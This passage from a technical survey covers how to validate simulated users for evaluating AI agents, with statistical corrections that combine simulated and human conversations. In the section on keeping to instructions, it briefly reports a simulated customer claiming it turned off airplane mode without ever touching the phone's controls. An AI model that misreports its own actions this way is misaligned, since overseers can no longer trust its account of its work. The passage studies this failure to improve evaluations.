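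*CollabLLM* seems to contradict these results, since its assistant was also trained with a prompted simulator and people liked it. Several differences between the two projects could explain this. *CollabLLM* started from a larger assistant and directly rewarded good documents and short conversations. Its participants rated a whole session with one assistant, while those in the later study compared single replies. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. For now, a prompted simulator is good enough to try for training, but tests with people need to confirm that the assistant has improved.

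### Partners in a cooperative game

Some research studies collaboration without conversation. In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, and both earn the same points for each soup. They can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's movements who will fetch the onions and who will go first through a narrow passage.

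Researchers test an agent with four kinds of partner:

- **Self-play:** the partner is a copy of the agent.
- **Cross-play:** the partner is an agent trained separately, often by the same method but from a different random starting point.
- **Imitation:** the partner is a model trained on recorded games to predict what a person would do next. Researchers call this behavior cloning.
- **Human play:** the partner is a person who hasn't met the agent before.

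In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler game that shows why self-play is misleading. Two players score by moving to different target squares. One pair of agents may learn that red always goes up and blue always goes down, and another pair may learn the reverse. Each pair plays perfectly in self-play. Cross-play exposes the problem, because red from the first pair and blue from the second both go up and neither scores.

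If cross-play only pairs agents trained by the same method, they may all have learned the same odd habit, in which case they will work well together but still confuse a person. Agents from different methods also play with different partners, so the methods don't all get the same test. An imitation partner avoids both problems because it has learned from people and every agent can play with the same one.

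Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced this version of Overcooked and the imitation partners that later studies use. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitation models on separate parts of the data, one to serve as a practice partner and the other as a test partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test partner. An agent that had trained with the practice partner did much better with the test partner.

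The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern with people. The agent trained with an imitation model did better in most kitchens, but only some of the differences were significant. The tests with the simulated partner had correctly shown which training method was better, but overstated its advantage.

Imitation partners are limited by how little human play they learn from. In the 2019 study, they sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into the other cook, and the researchers had to add a rule that made them take a random action. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) also describes such partners as close to human conventions but poor at handling new situations. An agent may therefore lose points because its imitation partner fails in a situation that a person would handle easily.

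### Whether the stand-ins chose the same winner

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, compared an imitation partner with 40 people. Their method, GOAT, repeatedly searches for practice partners with whom the agent does badly. It considers only partners that play well with a copy of themselves, so the agent doesn't practise with saboteurs. With the imitation partner, GOAT scored significantly higher than four rival methods in both kitchens tested.

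Results with people matched those with the imitation partner in only one of the two kitchens. In the harder kitchen, where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% more with people than the previous best method. In the easier one, it was not significantly better than two of its rivals. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the best agents were all close to the maximum score there. If so, tests with the imitation partner showed a difference that no longer mattered with people, who may be better than the model at making up for an agent's mistakes.

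The advantage in the harder kitchen may be less certain than it looks. One reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is implausibly small for 40 people who each played one round with each agent. This suggests that the test treated many related measurements as independent. If so, the tie in the easier kitchen is more convincing, because even a test that exaggerates significance showed no difference there.

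In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in cross-play, with imitation partners and with people. Their method, CECP, trains an agent with many partners in many randomly generated kitchens. Each of 73 participants played one short game with each of six agents, in random order, in one of two kitchens. The CECP agent had the highest average score with people, with the imitation partner and in cross-play. It had not trained in the test kitchens, whereas most of its rivals had.

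The same method therefore came first with all three kinds of partner. This is encouraging, but agreeing on a clear winner is easier than agreeing on the order of the other five methods. The imitation partners were also weaker evidence than their name suggests, because for each of the two kitchens that people played in, the test partner had learned from only five recorded games.

Overcooked may also be too simple to reveal much about other kinds of collaboration. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) found that agents usually fail with new partners because the game reaches positions they never saw in training. Training agents on more of these positions removed most of the problem without teaching them anything about their partners. The researchers built a new version of the game in which this training isn't enough and players have to agree on how to work together as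 they play. A simulated partner that ranks agents correctly in the original game could still fail to do so in the new one.

### Scores and players' preferences

In the 2026 study, players' opinions matched the scores. They rated CECP as the best at adapting to them, and as less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents. Earlier results are more mixed. Players found GOAT more adaptable in the harder kitchen, where it also scored best, but about as frustrating as the other agents. Jha and colleagues report that people rated their agent above every other method, but they report an advantage in points only over methods that train with a population of partners. People can like playing with an agent that doesn't earn the most points, perhaps because it moves predictably or stays out of their way.

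*CooT* (2025) gave 36 people more time with each partner, 32 rounds in all with four agents. The agent that scored best also got the highest ratings for collaboration and adaptability, and players often remarked that it improved during play. Eighteen people chose it as their favourite partner, twice as many as expected by chance. The other 18 preferred lower-scoring agents, so a developer who wants people to keep using an agent should ask them which one they would choose as well as measuring scores.

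## Checking a simulator before relying on it

A simulated user that works on one kind of task may fail on another. The simulator MIMESIS estimated an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks far more closely than three leading models did. But it came last of six simulators when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used it to replay sessions where people had built things like web apps and games with an agent. It received only a goal and the agent's messages, which makes it hard to judge a game.

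An evaluator therefore has to check a simulator on their own kind of task, by asking three questions:

1. Does each simulated user keep to its goal and constraints?
2. Does the group of simulated users behave like real users?
3. Do the simulated results rank agents as real users do?

This order starts with the check that needs the least data. The first question needs little more than the simulated user's instructions and its conversations, the second needs recordings of real users, and the third needs results from real users for several agents.

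### Keeping to the goal and the constraints

Jain and Sandhu test whether simulated customers follow their instructions on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 writes four to eight yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the customer waited to be asked before giving a phone number. A second model reviews the criteria, and Claude then marks each conversation without being told which model played the customer. A conversation passes only if the customer meets every criterion that applies. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed most often, in 86% of conversations, and GPT-5.4-mini least often, in 60%.

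The agent's success rate can't replace checking whether the simulated customer follows its instructions. The customer had broken them in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. On the phone-support tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

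The pass rate treats all violations alike, although some matter far more than others. The agent's success rate barely changed when customers disclosed information early, but it was 52 percentage points lower when they departed from their goal, a much rarer violation. An evaluator should therefore count each type of violation separately.

Programs should check the simulator wherever a log exists. In one phone-support conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never touched the phone's controls. Jain and Sandhu compared the phone's log with the actions each task required and found that the customer had missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations. Claude had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of those 54.

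A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still misrepresent the person if the instructions are wrong. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write user profiles from recorded sessions. One person had asked for accurate speech models that run on an ordinary processor, and the agent had picked two models. The profile listed those two models as the user's requirements, so a simulated user using that profile might reject another agent's equally good choice.

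When a simulated user stands for a particular person, the evaluator also has to compare the new conversation with the original one. In one session, a person repeatedly asked for a payment card image in 8K resolution. The simulated user's profile included this requirement, but the simulated user decided that a much smaller image was good enough for WhatsApp and approved it.

Other differences are harder to judge. A person who wanted to start a YouTube channel picked alternate history as the topic, while the simulated user picked internet mysteries. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count this as abandoning the goal. But the person had asked for suggestions and picked the topic during the conversation, so a real user talking to a different agent might also have picked a different one. Raters need a rule for distinguishing what the person wanted from the start and what they chose along the way.

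### Behaving like real users as a group

Some faults in a simulator are visible only across many conversations. For example, a person testing a game overlay complained that it was "just like not updating", while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix. Some real users also write like that, so one such message doesn't reveal a fault. But when GPT-5.6-Terra was the simulator, its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did, so the agent was getting far more technical help than it would from people.

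Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compare the two groups in four ways. The first is the mix of actions, such as reporting a fault, asking for a change or telling the agent to go on:

score = 100 × Σ min(p_sim, p_real)

Here p is an action's share of the users' messages. Suppose 30% of real users' messages report faults, 40% ask for changes and 30% tell the agent to continue, while the shares for simulated users are 10%, 30% and 60%. The score adds the smaller of the two shares for each action, which gives 10 + 30 + 30 = 70.

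The second comparison covers basic statistics, such as words per message and messages per session. The third asks how much of the information in a conversation came from the user. The fourth looks at reactions to errors. It takes the share of negative responses after an agent error, subtracts the share when there was no error, and compares this difference (Δ) between the groups:

score = 100 × (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2)

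This last scale can give a poor simulator a high score. If real users respond negatively 70% of the time after an error and 30% of the time otherwise, Δ is 0.4. A simulated user who approves everything has a Δ of 0, yet scores 80. An evaluator should look at both Δ values before trusting such a score.

Developers can also check whether conversations with simulated users fail for the same reasons as conversations with real ones. Kantharuban and Mueller sorted failures by whether the agent, the user or the software had caused them. When GPT-5.4 Mini played customers with profiles drawn from real chats, the agent's success rate came within 5 percentage points of its rate with people, but the share of failures caused by the customer was off by 38 points. A developer relying on these conversations would have been misled about what to fix in the agent, even though the overall success rate was nearly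 right.

They also tested whether a simulated user modelled on a particular person succeeded and failed on the same tasks as that person. The best result was an F1 score of 0.62, averaged over successes and failures. Random guesses with the right overall success rate would score about 0.50. Even a perfect simulator would fall short of 1, because the same person might get a different result on a second attempt. Still, with a score this low, a simulated failure is only weak evidence that a particular customer would have failed.

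### Damaging a simulator on purpose

An evaluator also needs to know whether these checks would detect a bad simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by damaging a simulator in ten different ways. They replayed each recorded session twice with the same agent, once with the normal simulated user and once with a damaged one, and checked whether the scores fell. They then did the same with three earlier sets of checks, adapted from SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and the toolkit *VISTA* (2026).

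| What the damaged user does | SimulatorArena notices | VISTA notices | SWE-Together notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses one agent's mistakes | No | No | No |
| Stays dissatisfied because the original agent was bad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops at about half the real session's length | No | No | Yes |
| States every requirement in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
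| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
| Forgets the constraints | No | No | Yes |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helps the agent debug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No |

The three earlier sets caught six, five and six of the ten kinds of damage, while the researchers' own set caught all ten. Together, the earlier sets caught every kind except favouritism, which an evaluator can detect only by comparing how the simulated user treats different agents.

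The criterion is easy to meet, because a set gets credit if any one of its measures falls reliably, even if the others rise. Sets with more measures are also more likely to meet it by chance. If a kind of damage had no effect, each measure would still have about a 2.5% chance of appearing to fall reliably. The chance that at least one would do so is about 18% for eight independent measures, roughly the number in the new set, and about 7% for VISTA's three.

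Average scores can also fall reliably but only slightly. When the simulated user forgot its constraints, the damaged conversation scored lower on the new set's best measure in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Such a measure can reveal a problem across hundreds of conversations but can't identify the bad ones. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the damaged conversations, the best single measure accepted only 10% of the undamaged ones.

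Some damage raised the scores. Groups of simulated users who stopped early always scored higher than undamaged groups on the new set's overall measure of group behavior. The undamaged simulator talked longer than real users, so cutting it short brought session lengths closer to the real ones. Groups in which half the users approved broken work had a more realistic mix of actions than undamaged groups 83% of the time. The undamaged users probably complained more than real ones, so adding some who never complained brought the average closer to that of real users. The mix of actions reliably showed the damage only when every user approved broken work.

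The perfect result is also less impressive because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the new checks, and sorted both into the same three levels. They took several faults from earlier research, which helps, but a fairer test would use faults chosen by someone else.

Reading the conversations is an unreliable alternative. Two people who tried to tell the damaged conversations from the undamaged ones were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They did worst, at 50%, when the user had stated every requirement early. In VISTA's own human check, two graduate students rated how human and consistent the simulated users were, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.45). Such ratings can identify obviously artificial users, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard.

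The method is more useful to other evaluators than the ten-out-of-ten result. Without recruiting new human participants, they can tell their own simulated user to approve whatever the agent delivers, rerun a hundred tasks, and see whether the checks detect the change.

### Ranking agents as real users do

The third question matters most to someone choosing between agents. In the test by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the user's reactions to each agent. Accepting the work or ending the session adds a point, and correcting or rejecting the work subtracts one. Each agent's average points per reaction determines its rank.

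The researchers ran six simulators on the same 351 real sessions. The ranking column in the table combines the order of the agents with the size of the gaps between them. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

| Simulated user | Ranking | Group behavior | Individual sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
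| Researchers' profiles, GPT-5.6-Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Researchers' profiles, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led in all three columns. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score by one point, but SimulatorArena's method ranked agents better, so it would be the more sensible choice for that purpose.

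One simulator's agreement with the reference ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.67. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so 0.67 means 30 pairs were in the right order and 6 in the wrong one. The other simulator, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.44, or 26 right and 10 wrong. A difference of four pairs is weak evidence that one simulator is better than the other.

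The reference ranking has problems too. It came from about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent, but the same Claude model labelled those users' reactions. If Claude mislabels blunt messages as rejections, it may do so for both real and simulated users, and the two rankings could agree partly because they share that error. The scoring also gives a point when a user ends the session, even if the user gave up in frustration. Checking the simulator against people's direct comparisons of agents, or against errors found by independent reviewers, would avoid both problems.

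A simulated user can fail to distinguish good agents from bad ones. In one example, a person had asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images, and another delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Why sounding human isn't enough

Many researchers test a simulator by training a classifier to tell its sessions from real ones. In *SIMEVAL-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) asked whether this test predicts how well simulated users rank search systems. The four simulators were simple models of which results people click, and one of them imitated the behavior of a language model. The reference ranking of ten artificial search systems came from human judgments of which documents were relevant.

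Across 48 runs, the classifier's results had almost no correlation with ranking accuracy (r = 0.09). Simpler comparisons correlated with it more strongly. Simulators that clicked about as far down the results page as real users did tended to rank systems more accurately (r = −0.43 between the mismatch in click depth and ranking accuracy).

In a large log of web searches, the classifier could easily tell two of the simulators from real users, and about equally well, but only one of them ranked the systems accurately (τ = 0.82). The other's ranking was close to chance (τ = 0.07) because it clicked on results by position, regardless of relevance. A simulated user who approves broken work has the same defect, since its behavior doesn't depend on the quality of the work.

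These results don't show that click depth is a good substitute for the classifier. The 48 runs are six repeats of four simulators on two datasets, so the correlations depend heavily on how each measure scores the one bad simulator. In the smaller dataset, the bad simulator matched real click depth better than two simulators that ranked systems well. On the large web log alone, the classifier's results did correlate with ranking accuracy (r = 0.51). An evaluator who can measure ranking agreement directly should do so rather than look for a better measure of realism.

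### Close agents and absolute scores

A high ranking agreement may come mostly from pairs of candidates that are easy to tell apart. In *AutoSim*, a language model plays a search user and rates the passages that 12 search systems find. The ranking of systems based on these ratings agreed with the ranking based on official relevance judgments at τ = 0.66 for the 2023 test collection and 0.91 for 2024. Among the six systems closest in quality, agreement was 0.33 for 2023 (10 of 15 pairs in the right order) and 0.87 for 2024 (14 of 15). An evaluator should therefore include some close candidates in a validation study and report the agreement on them separately.

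In AutoSim, the model ranked the systems at least as well when it judged the passages without imitating a user. Simulating users more realistically didn't change the ranking, but it made the estimates of how well the search worked more accurate.

On a set of difficult searches, real users' queries found something relevant 14% of the time. The prompted simulator's queries did so 57% of the time, so it hid many of the failures. Telling the prompted simulator to write shorter queries removed only part of this overestimate. Training the simulator on real users' messages lowered its rate to 14%, the same as real users. On an easier set of searches, none of the simulators had a detectable bias. The trained simulator is therefore most useful to a developer deciding whether a system is good enough to release.

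### When several simulators agree

Comparing several simulators needs no human data, but their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because they can all share the same error. Suppose three simulated users put agent A's success rate at 80%, 81% and 82%, and agent B's at 74%, 75% and 76%, while the true rates with people are 64% and 58%. Every estimate is 16 to 18 points too high. Agent A's lead of 6 points is still right, because each simulator overestimates both agents by the same amount. If all three simulators overrated long reports, and only agent A wrote them, the lead would be wrong too and the simulators would still agree.

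Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much of their error language models share when they answer survey questions. Six models played people from 12 countries and answered 60 questions that real people had answered. All six shared 58% of the variation in their errors, so comparing the models with each other couldn't reveal that part. About two thirds of this shared error was the same in every country and cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries.

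Disagreement was therefore better at identifying wrong differences between countries than wrong estimates for a single country. But even when the models mostly agreed, the differences were often wrong. Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Of the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 54.8% were off by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 63.7% before any were set aside.

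These were survey answers, and nobody has shown that simulated users share errors to the same extent when they work with agents. The errors may also cancel less when comparing agents than when comparing countries, because simulated users respond to each agent's behavior. Agreement between simulators is therefore not a good reason to skip collecting human data, though disagreement can show which comparisons need it most.

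### A short procedure

An evaluator needs results from several agents working with real people to go beyond the first four steps below. Those four steps are enough to justify using the simulator to find faults in an agent, provided a person confirms the faults, but not to decide which of two agents is better.

| Step | What to do | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the instructions | Compare each profile with the session it came from | It lists the old agent's choices as requirements, or annoyance with that agent as a personality trait |
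| 2. Check single conversations | Compare them with the instructions, using tool logs where possible | The user changes the goal, drops a constraint, invents a fact or claims an action it never took |
| 3. Check the group | Compare actions, reactions to errors and causes of failure with those of real users | Feedback is the same for good and bad work, or the success rate matches but the causes of failure don't |
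| 4. Damage the simulator | Make it approve everything, forget constraints or favour one agent | The scores stay the same or rise |
| 5. Check the ranking | Compare it with human results for several agents, including close ones, that don't rely on the same model rater | The order differs, or agreement disappears once the weakest agents are left out |
| 6. Change the simulator | Repeat the comparison with a model from another company | The preferred agent changes |

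## Combining many simulated conversations with a small human sample

A simulator that passes most of these checks can still overestimate an agent's success rate by ten or twenty points, but its results may be useful. A hundred conversations with people can show how far off the simulator is, while a thousand simulated ones cover tasks the people never reached. A method from survey statistics combines the two and avoids the simulator's bias however poor the simulator is, although the resulting estimate can be less precise than one from the human sample alone.

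### Choosing the human sample

The correction needs paired tasks, which a person and a simulated user each do with the same agent. The evaluator should draw these tasks at random from the full set, within each domain and level of difficulty, and recruit people from every user group the agent will serve. If participants pick the tasks themselves and avoid the hard ones, the correction will reflect only easy tasks.

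Two domains, three levels of difficulty and three user groups make 18 combinations, so 100 conversations allow five or six for each. That is enough to cover every combination but far too few to correct each one separately.

An evaluator studying a small group can recruit more of its members and then weight the results. Suppose 10% of a shop's customers write in a second language, but they make up half the human sample. The success rate with people is 20 points below the simulated rate for this group and 8 points below it for everyone else. The unweighted average gap is 14 points, but the right correction for the shop as a whole is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8, or 9.2 points. The evaluator should also report the groups separately, because an overall figure can hide gaps like the one between dialect groups in *Lost in Simulation*.

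The simulated users need the same mix. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to assemble a group of simulated users, such as copying the proportions in real data, giving each group equal numbers, or including extra users who face particular difficulties. Only copying the real proportions gives results that describe a whole population without weighting.

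The conversations used to improve a simulator must be separate from those used to correct its results. If an evaluator rewrites the simulator's prompt until the gap on the paired tasks shrinks from 12 points to 2, but the gap on other tasks is still 8, the correction will be 6 points too small. It is safest to split the data by both person and task, and to leave the simulator's model, prompt and settings unchanged once it has been tuned. User profiles can cause the same problem. If the simulator gets profiles taken from the paired conversations but has none for the other tasks, it will look more accurate on the paired tasks than it is elsewhere.

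### The corrected estimate

The average result with people equals the average simulated result plus the average difference between the two. An evaluator can estimate the simulated average from many tasks and the difference from the few that people also did. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a general method for combining a model's predictions with a small set of real measurements. For a success rate, the estimate is

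corrected rate = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here f is the simulated result on a task (1 for success, 0 for failure), Y is the result with a person, the X̃ⱼ are the N tasks with only simulated users, and the Xᵢ are the n paired tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On 100 further tasks, it succeeds 60% of the time with people and 72% with the simulator. The corrected rate is 75 + (60 − 72), or 63%.

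We can also write this sum as 60 + (75 − 72). The simulator did 3 points worse on the paired tasks than on the rest, which suggests that the paired tasks were slightly harder than average, so the estimate raises the human result by 3 points. The simulated conversations have to cover additional tasks because running the simulator another thousand times on the same 100 tasks would not show whether those tasks are typical. The phone-support part of τ²-bench suits this method because its program generated far more tasks than the benchmark uses.

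### When the simulator helps

The two parts of the estimate come from different tasks, so their variances add:

standard error = √(s²(Y − f)/n + s²(f)/N)

With 1,000 simulated tasks, s²(f)/N is tiny. Most of the uncertainty comes from the differences on the 100 paired tasks, which depend on whether people and the simulator succeed on the same tasks. Both of these patterns fit the example:

| Tasks out of 100 | Correlation about 0.3 | Correlation about 0.7 |
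|---|---|---|
| Success with both | 50 | 59 |
| Success only with the person | 10 | 1 |
| Success only with the simulator | 22 | 13 |
| Success with neither | 18 | 27 |

The human sample alone has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.049. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.057 if the correlation is 0.3 and about 0.039 if it is 0.7. In this example, the correction improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.5, and a weaker simulator adds noise. The average gap doesn't matter here, so a simulator whose success rate is 12 points too high can be more useful than one whose rate is exactly right, if it is better at identifying the hard tasks.

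Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this problem by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate on the N tasks − simulated rate on the paired tasks)

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the simulator, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction. The covariance, Cov(Y, f), is large when human and simulated conversations tend to succeed on the same tasks. The last column of the table below gives the number of human conversations needed to reach the same precision without a simulator.

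| Correlation | λ | Estimate | Standard error, plain | Standard error, weighted | Equivalent human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 60.9% | 0.057 | 0.047 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 61.5% | 0.049 | 0.043 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 62.1% | 0.039 | 0.036 | 180 |

In large samples, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as an estimate from the human sample alone. With only a few dozen pairs, λ is uncertain and the weighted estimate may be less precise.

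Both versions assume that the paired tasks and people represent the ones the evaluator cares about. Data from a hundred university students can correct a simulator's estimate for university students, but the corrected estimate may be wrong for pensioners, even if its confidence interval is narrow. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the human data when the sample differs from the target population in known ways, such as age. Reweighting by age works only if people of the same age in the sample and in the target population would get similar results. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2025) combines reweighting with a model of the outcomes, so that the estimate remains valid if either the weights or the model is correct. Reweighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the sample.

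### What current simulators would add

The closest published uses of these corrections seem to involve survey respondents and robots rather than simulated users of agents. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few paired real and simulated robot trials with many simulated ones. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski et al., 2025) corrects simulated survey answers with a small set of human ones, and *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies the weighted version of that correction to each survey question separately.

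The gains with simulated people have been small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas improved precision no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have. In the survey study, the gain was at most 14%. For a simple average, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human responses.

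Simulated customers may do no better. Kantharuban and Mueller's best F1 score for matching individual people's successes and failures was 0.62. If a simulator has the right overall success rate, this score equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, so ρ was only about 0.24. In the example above, the plain correction would then raise the standard error to 0.060, while the weighted one would lower it to 0.048, as much as adding about six human conversations would.

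Adding simulated conversations may not be worth the cost. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid for tutoring sessions, 1,100 simulated conversations would cost $99, which would pay for about 18 more human ones. The simulator would need a correlation of about 0.4 to be a better use of the money. The case for simulation is stronger when suitable people, such as specialist doctors, are hard to find at any price. This comparison also leaves out the value of simulated conversations for finding faults.

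One inexpensive improvement is to run the simulator several times on each task and average the results. Suppose a single run correlates at 0.3 with the human result, and two runs of the same task correlate at 0.5 with each other. Averaging five runs raises the correlation with the human result to about 0.39. The evaluator has to do this for every task, including those without human results. More runs soon add little, because averaging removes only the simulator's randomness and not its errors about what people find hard.

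### When errors differ between agents

A simulator's error cancels in a comparison only if it is the same for both agents. Suppose agent A acts on whatever the customer has said so far, while agent B asks before it acts. The simulated customer volunteers the important details, which helps A more than B, because B would have asked for them anyway. The results might look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
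|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 1,000 tasks | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| Simulator, 100 paired tasks | 76% | 71% | 5 points |
| People, same 100 tasks | 58% | 63% | −5 points |
| Correction | −18 points | −8 points | −10 points |
| Corrected rate | 60% | 64% | −4 points |

An evaluator who tested only A with people and then subtracted 18 points from both agents' scores would still have put A ahead. Each agent therefore needs its own conversations with people.

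A hundred pairs per agent are too few to be conclusive in this example. If the correlation is 0.3 and the two sets of conversations are independent, the 10-point difference between the corrections has a standard error of about 8 points. Four times as many pairs would halve that error. If people try both agents on the same tasks, the evaluator can also apply the weighted formula directly to the difference between the agents. The simulator then improves the estimate only to the extent that it predicts where one agent does better than the other.

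Errors can differ between agents for other reasons. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) points out that users' frustration in recorded conversations may come from the unhelpful agent they were talking to. A simulator trained on those recordings may express frustration with a better agent too. A simulated user may also favour one agent. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately caused such favouritism, it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

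The agents may also meet different users without the evaluator noticing. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a simulated experiment is really an observational study, in which the groups may differ in more than the treatment. In one test, an agent discussed a book or film either favourably or unfavourably. The researchers asked the simulated users about traits such as politics, income and religion to adjust for differences between the groups. Testing both agents with users simulated from the same detailed profiles should reduce this problem.

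*PRISM-X* (2026) has a useful design for such comparisons. People talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o, given each person's profile, held its own conversations with the same models, in random order, and ranked them. In a second version of the simulation, GPT-4o ranked the models from the person's own transcripts, which helps separate errors in judging a conversation from errors in holding one.

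### Reusing a correction for a new agent

Developers release new versions often, so they may want to reuse a correction measured on an earlier version. Zerhoudi tested a similar shortcut on simulated survey answers, by measuring the simulators' average error in seven countries and subtracting it from their estimates for five others. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction helped more on questions where the error had varied less across the first seven countries. The error fell by 12.3 points for the third of questions where it had varied least, but by only 1.9 points for the third where it had varied most.

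An evaluator with human results for several agents can check whether the correction stays about the same from one agent to the next. If the corrections for five earlier agents were all between 10 and 13 points, a similar correction is a reasonable provisional guess for the sixth, but not if they ranged from 2 to 20.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) gives two conditions that must hold for a correction learned from old comparisons to work on a new one. The simulated result must capture everything about the change that affects people, and the relationship between simulated and human results must stay the same. Suppose a new agent is as accurate as earlier ones but takes a minute to reply. Real customers may give up, but the delay doesn't affect simulated customers, so a correction learned from faster agents won't account for it.

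Persson and colleagues also tried corrections on 417 experiments from the news site Upworthy, in which readers saw different headlines for the same article. Phrasing the headline as a question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, an old model, correctly predicted a drop but put it at 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. The two best corrections increased the predicted drop to 0.072 and 0.079 points, or 62% and 68% of the real effect. The researchers conclude that these corrections closed the gap, because the remaining difference was within the margin of error, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether that difference was due to chance.

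### What to report

A reader can judge a result that relies on simulated users only if the report states:

- **The simulator.** This means the model and version, the full prompt, the settings, the source of any user profiles and the date of the runs. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also warns that results depend on the choice of simulator.
- **The agent and the tasks.** The report should name the agent's version and tools, the benchmark's version, and how the evaluator chose the tasks.
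- **The human sample.** Readers need the number of people and conversations, how the evaluator recruited them, which user groups they came from, and any exclusions. The report should also say which human conversations helped to build the simulator.
- **Results with each partner.** These are the success rate with people, the simulator's rate on the same tasks and on all tasks, and the corrected rate with its confidence interval and λ. Runs that crashed or went missing belong here too.
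- **The order of the agents.** The report should say whether the order was the same with people as with the simulator, and whether the differences were larger than chance would explain.

The full prompt matters because small omissions can reverse a result. Zhu, Hou and colleagues had simulated clients judge two revisions of a contract letter. With personas in the prompt, the clients accepted the revision that changed both the payment and liability terms 17.25 percentage points more often than the one that changed only liability. Without personas, they accepted it 15.5 points less often. Other parts of the prompt also differed, so the personas may not have been the only cause.

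The report on agents A and B above would state that A scored 6 points higher than B in simulation, that people did 5 points better with B on the paired tasks, and that 100 pairs per agent were too few to tell which agent is better.
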